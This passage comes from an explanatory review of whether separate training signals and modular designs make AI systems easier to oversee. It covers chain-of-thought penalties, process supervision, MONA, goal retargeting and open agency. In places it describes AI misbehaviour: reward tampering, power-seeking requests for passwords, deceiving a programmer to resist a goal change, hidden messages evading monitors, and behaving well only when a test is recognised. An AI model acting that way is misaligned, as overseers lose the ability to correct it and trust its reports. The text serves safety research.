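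The penalty can also affect the reasoning through the shared parameters. Even if it appears only in the second term, that term changes $\theta$, which the model also uses to write its reasoning. A model that learns to avoid a word in its answers may start to avoid it everywhere. The remedy is to have one model write the reasoning and another write the answer, an arrangement called mind and face. This separates two parts of a text, much as GRAFT's two adapters separated two kinds of behaviour.

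Neither remedy blocks the other's route. Two separate models still allow the penalty to pass back to the reasoning, and withholding the penalty still leaves the parameters shared. With both remedies, the reasoning model has parameters $\phi$, the answer model has parameters $\psi$, and the updates are proportional to

$$R\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(r\mid q)\qquad\text{and}\qquad (R-P)\,\nabla_\psi\log\pi_\psi(a\mid q,r).$$

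This comes close to the separate parameters and signals that Chang and colleagues require, except that both updates still use the task reward $R$. Without $R$, training would not reward useful reasoning.

The researchers tried the remedies in three settings, with ten training runs for each result:

| Task | What the penalty discouraged in the answer | Effect of using both remedies |
|---|---|---|
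| Puzzle solved by typing commands | Mentions of the program that checks the solution | No spillover, and the reward stayed high |
| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial | Writing out the expanded derivative | Most of the lost reasoning returned, at the same reward |
| Questions that come with a hint | Mentions of the hint | The reasoning mentioned the hint about as often as without a penalty, but the reward fell almost to zero |

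The remedies preserved the reasoning with little or no loss of reward in two of the three settings. In the third, each remedy used alone also lowered the reward. The paper's abstract claims an improvement in both the reasoning and task performance without mentioning this exception.

The polynomial task also shows that spillover can change how a model solves a problem. The model normally wrote out the expanded derivative and then factored it. After training with the penalty on answers, the expanded derivative disappeared from the reasoning too, but the model still solved the task. The model had changed its method rather than misreporting the old one, so an auditor who had examined it before this training would have had to start again.

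### What component audits leave out

Two components can each meet their specification and still fail together. Suppose the warehouse robot's perception component reports the distance to an obstacle accurately, but half a second late. Its planner orders a stop whenever the reported distance falls below 0.8 metres, and its action component can stop the robot almost at once. At one metre per second, the robot is about 0.3 metres from the obstacle when the order comes. At two metres per second, it would travel a metre during the delay, so it hits the obstacle before the order comes. Auditing each component separately would not reveal a fault, because the collision depends on the delay, the threshold and the speed together.

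Small errors can combine in the same way. In Koh and colleagues' independent bird model, the concept component was wrong on only 3.4 per cent of its judgements, but it made 112 judgements for each picture, so it made about 3.8 errors per picture on average. The answer component had learned only from correct lists of concepts. Together, the two components misidentified 24 per cent of the birds. An audit of the concept component alone would have correctly reported 96.6 per cent accuracy, but that figure would have been misleading about the accuracy of the whole model.

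A better audit of the first component cannot fully solve this. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that no property of the concept predictions alone can guarantee that corrections will work, because their effect also depends on the component that uses the predictions. With Koh and colleagues' linear layer, for example, the concept predictions were the same as before, and only the second component's use of them had changed.

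The auditor therefore also has to run the assembled agent. An interface with a defined meaning makes those runs more informative, because the auditor can insert a delayed distance, a wrong concept or a rare combination of inputs there and see what the later components do, without waiting for the camera to produce it. But the number of possible tests grows quickly. If each of the robot's three components can be in ten different conditions, testing them separately takes 30 tests, while testing every combination takes 1,000. Each movement also changes what the robot will perceive next, so some combinations appear only after a long sequence of actions.

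## Would separable training make advanced AI easier to oversee and correct?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, even when the systems become more capable than the people who check them. Some argue that separate training signals would help, because people could then inspect or replace one part of a system at a time. Most of the arguments come from essays, and only a few have experimental support.

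### Supervising steps instead of results

In *The spectrum* (2022), Ought, a research organisation that builds AI tools for reasoning, compares two ways of training. Outcome supervision trains a system on its final result, as end-to-end training does. Process supervision divides the task into steps that make sense individually and trains each step on its own human examples or feedback.

For example, a system that answers questions could have one network that writes web searches, another that picks out relevant passages and a third that summarises them. Under process supervision, the first network learns from searches that people wrote or approved, so an inspector can check whether a given search is sensible. If the network instead learns from ratings of the final answer, it is trained to write whatever searches lead to high ratings.

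Ought's example of outcome supervision is MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level. One of its networks resembles a model of the world in that it predicts the state that will follow each move. Because all the networks were trained together, the predicted states need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Similarly, Subramanian and colleagues' components often did not do the jobs they were named for.

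Ought expects that process supervision can train systems for tasks whose results arrive too late to learn from, such as forecasting a policy's effects over 30 years. It also expects process supervision to reduce a system's incentive to game the measure of success, for instance by tampering with a sensor.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) provides some experimental support. OpenAI compared two reward models for mathematics, one trained on feedback about each step of a solution and one trained on feedback about only the final answer. The first was much more reliable, though OpenAI did not know whether this would hold outside mathematics. The experiment also tested feedback on separate steps rather than separate components, since a single language model wrote all the steps.

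Ought concedes that end-to-end training could almost always improve a system on any single measure, and that developers may not be able to eliminate such training. A developer might start with meaningful components, then train them all on the final score until they lose their meaning. Ought hopes that one component of a process-based system could reject changes that blur the roles of the others. One reader asked why the system's owners would keep this safeguard when dropping it would improve their results.

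The same reader suggested a commercial reason for separate components. A maker of robot arms could combine a general vision network with a general action network and share the cost of training them with many other users. Morrison and colleagues avoided retraining by using separate experts, which gives this suggestion some support.

Another reader doubted that complicated processes are easier to understand than outcomes. If a developer knows what a system was trained to achieve and in what environment, its failures may be easier to predict than those of a program with thousands of lines. Scarce human supervision might then be better used for specifying the outcome. This seems right for a parcel delivery, where anyone can check the result, but less so for a 30-year forecast. Neither side offers an experiment that compares the two methods with equal amounts of supervision.

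### Cutting the credit between steps

A readable list of steps doesn't show how a system chose them. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes (2023) imagines an AI that develops a cheaper laser sensor for cars by repeatedly thinking, printing a proposed step and carrying it out. People can read the proposals, but the thinking behind them could still be dangerous, and Byrnes wanted a plan for preventing that rather than just a hope.

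He found a more definite plan in a version by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. People score a proposed step before seeing its consequences, and the score trains only the thinking that led to that step. Credit never passes back through a period when the AI acted on the world. This works like a stop-gradient between moments, and has since been named MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

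Suppose the AI can request access to one database or ask for every password in the company. An auditor gives the database request 7 points and the password request 4. Having all the passwords would help the AI do its next step better, raising that step's score from 5 to 9. Training on the total score therefore favours asking for the passwords, by 13 points to 12, while training each step on its own score favours requesting the single database, by 7 points to 4.

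Byrnes thinks this would stop training from gradually reinforcing attempts to gain power. The AI could still learn to make its proposals look better than they are, though he considers this less dangerous. He is more worried that the AI could develop its own goals about the future. Predicting what an auditor will approve often requires predicting what will happen next, and an AI that learns to make such predictions may come to care about the outcome. Training would not remove such a goal as long as the goal led to approved proposals. In a new situation, the AI might pursue the goal against the auditor's wishes, and a correction could come too late.

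Byrnes also expects a high "alignment tax": the safer system would be much less capable, at least once AI becomes far more advanced. The AI would choose each step only by how it looks to an auditor, even if that step ruins the project. An unusual step might make sense only because of something the AI learned ten steps earlier, so the auditor might have to repeat much of the project to judge it fairly. Byrnes allows that the tax might be zero or even negative for current systems.

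These claims rest on argument. The closest experiment is Drori and colleagues' separation of reasoning from answers, which had mixed results.

### Does learning to act require a protected predictor?

Byrnes focuses on what a training signal teaches an agent to care about. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski (2019) asks more generally how the method of assigning credit shapes the resulting agent.

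Learning to predict is easier than learning to act because a prediction can be checked against what happens. If a robot predicts that an aisle is clear and then finds it blocked, training can shift the prediction toward "blocked". When the robot acts, it observes what followed but not what another action would have led to, and it may be unable to tell which of its earlier actions caused the result. Demski calls this difference the "gradient gap".

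In the usual solution, one component learns to predict future reward, and another uses those predictions to learn which actions are good. If the predicted reward rises from 0.4 to 0.7 after the robot turns left, the action component can learn from the rise long before the parcel arrives.

The first component has to learn from how accurate its predictions are, not from how well they serve the second component. Otherwise it could learn to predict 0.9 after every turn, and its predictions could no longer be used to tell good actions from bad ones. Demski compares this to a weakness of Holland's bucket brigade, in which "parasites" could earn money by triggering useful rules without contributing anything.

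If Demski is right, a capable agent needs at least one boundary between training signals. One drawback is that a component trained only for accuracy doesn't learn which predictions matter or how much computing time to give them. The boundary also makes the agent less unified, since one part pursues accuracy and the other pursues reward. Demski also conjectures that every method of learning leaves an agent indifferent to some consequences of its actions, so that no method trains it to pursue its goal by every possible route.

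He calls this part of the essay conjecture and says he does not assign it a high probability. He also discusses possible exceptions. Policy-gradient methods can learn to act without a separate predictor, though their corrections are noisier, and evolution selects directly for reproductive success. Even if every advanced agent needed a protected predictor, people might be unable to read what the predictor had learned.

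### A fixed part that trains the learned parts

Byrnes has proposed a design with a boundary of this kind, based on his account of the human brain. A "steering subsystem" is fixed code that supplies the reward, and the rest of the agent learns. A "thought generator" generates possible plans, and "thought assessors" learn to predict, among other things, how much reward each plan will bring. The agent keeps plans that score well and discards the others.

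Developers could inspect the fixed code and know that training would not change it. But many goals can fit the same history of rewards. If the steering subsystem penalises every lie that people detect, the agent could learn to dislike lying or to dislike getting caught. An audit of the fixed code can't show which it learned.

Making the assessors more accurate leads to a dilemma. Suppose the warehouse robot gets one point for each parcel recorded on a counter, and that it could rewrite the counter to show a million. A perfectly accurate assessor would value rewriting the counter at a million points, so the robot would do it. If the assessor gives the plan a low value, the robot leaves the counter alone, but the assessor has failed to predict the reward, which is a form of misalignment by Byrnes's definition.

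He answers that a correction should be judged by whether it brings the assessor closer to what the designers intended, not by whether it is accurate. Training should therefore leave out the correction that teaches the robot the value of tampering. To do this, the designers would need a way to recognise a plan to tamper among the agent's thoughts. Byrnes suggests that the reward could depend partly on what the agent is thinking, but he says nobody yet knows how to solve the overall problem. An agent that understands its own learning might also influence it by choosing what to think about.

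In an experiment by Ward and colleagues, a model learned to rig the program that checked its solutions, which supports part of this concern. The experiment did not test Byrnes's design, and the dilemma about accurate predictors remains a theoretical argument.

### Can a goal be a component of its own?

An agent's learned goal is separate from the fixed reward code and could be anywhere in the agent's parameters. Oversight would be easier if the goal were in one place where people could read and replace it.

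*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes a way to do this called "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would first find the AI's internal concept for a suitable goal, such as what the user intends. They would then find the process that searches for ways to reach goals and connect it to that concept. For the warehouse robot, this could mean finding the planner's input for "bay 3" and replacing it with "bay 5".

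The proposal requires an AI whose internal concepts correspond to human ones, and a search process that can work on different goals. If both conditions hold, people could set the goal directly instead of hoping that training had produced the right one. They would still have to choose a good goal, and Wentworth does not consider the method reliable enough for a superintelligence. He expects researchers would need to replace the goal repeatedly throughout training, before an unwanted one could become established.

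The method also requires much better tools for reading networks, and these are not yet available. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes his interpretability team's shift to what he calls a more pragmatic vision. This shift doesn't rule out Wentworth's proposal.

In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that advanced systems would contain such a general search process. A computer can't compare $10^{100}$ plans with only $10^{15}$ operations. It needs heuristics, or shortcuts, to find a few promising plans, and these may work for only one goal. Changing the goal would then leave the agent with the wrong shortcuts.

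Wentworth replied that some shortcuts depend on the environment instead of the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance between any two points gives a rough guide to the route. People also apply general planning skills to unfamiliar tasks, as when a colleague of his had two days to find housing for 13 people. Shah accepted that a search process could call itself on smaller problems, and that people might be able to replace only the main goal. He still expected trained systems to rely more on specialised habits.

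Another participant gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. If someone changed its goal from winning to having as many pawns as possible, its methods for judging positions would still estimate the chance of winning, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. A retargeted AI might therefore pursue its new goal much less effectively than its competitors pursued theirs. Others replied that this would matter less if developers retargeted every powerful system or if competition were weak.

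### What training would have to do

If the warehouse robot always delivers to bay 3 during training, it can learn a fixed series of turns, which earns the same reward as a planner that reads the destination from a goal component. The robot will then still drive to bay 3 after an engineer changes the destination in that component to "bay 5". Varying the destination during training would make the reward depend on reading it from the component. The hypothesis of modularly varying goals relies on similar variation, although simulations have not consistently supported the hypothesis.

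The entry would also need a fixed meaning, such as a position on a map, so that someone else could write a valid replacement. Training would have to prevent the planner from working out the goal from other information. For instance, if every parcel for bay 3 came in a red box, the planner could learn to follow the colour and ignore the entry.

Agents can learn to accept some kinds of goal as an input. Wang and colleagues' simulated robots, for example, learned to reach different target positions. But an overseer might also want to correct a learned behavior, such as driving too close to people, which a new destination will not change. There is much less evidence that training can put a broad aim, such as respecting the user's intentions, into one replaceable component.

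### Separate roles instead of one agent

Developers could also avoid building a single agent with a goal of its own. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler (2023) proposes dividing a large task among several AI systems. Some generate plans, others criticise them, and others carry out the chosen plan within a fixed budget and schedule. People give the planners a goal as a prompt and help choose among their proposals. Drexler later argued that language models can readily play these different roles.

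The arrangement separates roles without limiting how capable each system can be. The systems that carry out its plans must be able to interpret them, and people may be able to read them too. People can reject a badly explained plan or change the goal before work begins.

When people only choose among proposed plans, the planner still determines most of the content. Picking one of eight proposals supplies only three bits of information, because $2^3=8$. A reader of Drexler's essay pointed out that even a choice among four billion proposals supplies only about 32 bits, or four bytes, while a detailed plan takes up thousands of bytes. The reader suggested asking people to compare successive proposals, since repeated feedback would provide more information.

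Another reader objected that well-behaved components can still form a harmful system. Corporations full of well-meaning employees can cause harm, and people who each behave reasonably can exhaust a shared resource. The warehouse robot's collision after a late distance reading was a simpler example. A group's goals can also be hard to change even if no single member defends them.

In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Carlsmith compares open agency to a corporation whose written plans and memos show what drives its decisions. Such records help only if they are faithful to the actual reasoning. Capable components might hide messages in ordinary text, or coordinate without communicating by predicting one another's behaviour. He suggests using components too weak to plot against people, or paraphrasing components' messages to remove hidden signals.

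Hayler and colleagues' experiments suggest that silent coordination is difficult for some current models. But those models were playing a simple game, so the result is weak evidence about whether more capable systems could learn to coordinate against an overseer.

Carlsmith also expects open agency to become more expensive than end-to-end training, especially if most of the important reasoning must be readable, but he thinks the extra cost could still be worth paying for some work. The experiments on other kinds of separation did not measure the cost of making an advanced agent's reasoning readable.

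### When the rest of the agent works around a change

Replacing one component may not change the agent's behaviour for long if the others keep learning from the old reward, just as $b$ made up for a restricted $a$ in the two-number network. If an engineer changes the robot's destination but keeps rewarding deliveries to bay 3, the planner can learn to ignore the new destination. Freezing the planner or changing the reward would prevent this.

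A capable planner might also work around a change without any further training. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open a laptop to change its goal. If the change succeeds, the AI will no longer work on a cure, so under its current goal, deceiving the programmer scores better than accepting the change. Separate parameters do not remove this incentive, so the agent would also need to want people to remain able to correct it, a property known as corrigibility.

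The first kind of compensation follows directly from how training works, and several experiments have shown components adapting to one another. The argument about deliberate resistance is more speculative, although Carlsmith notes that researchers have observed related behavior in models.

Testing the agent after its goal is replaced might not show whether it has adopted the new one. Nanda describes tests in which Anthropic found no misaligned behaviour in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model had recognised that it was being tested. An agent that can recognise tests could appear to follow its new goal during testing, then return to its old one afterwards.
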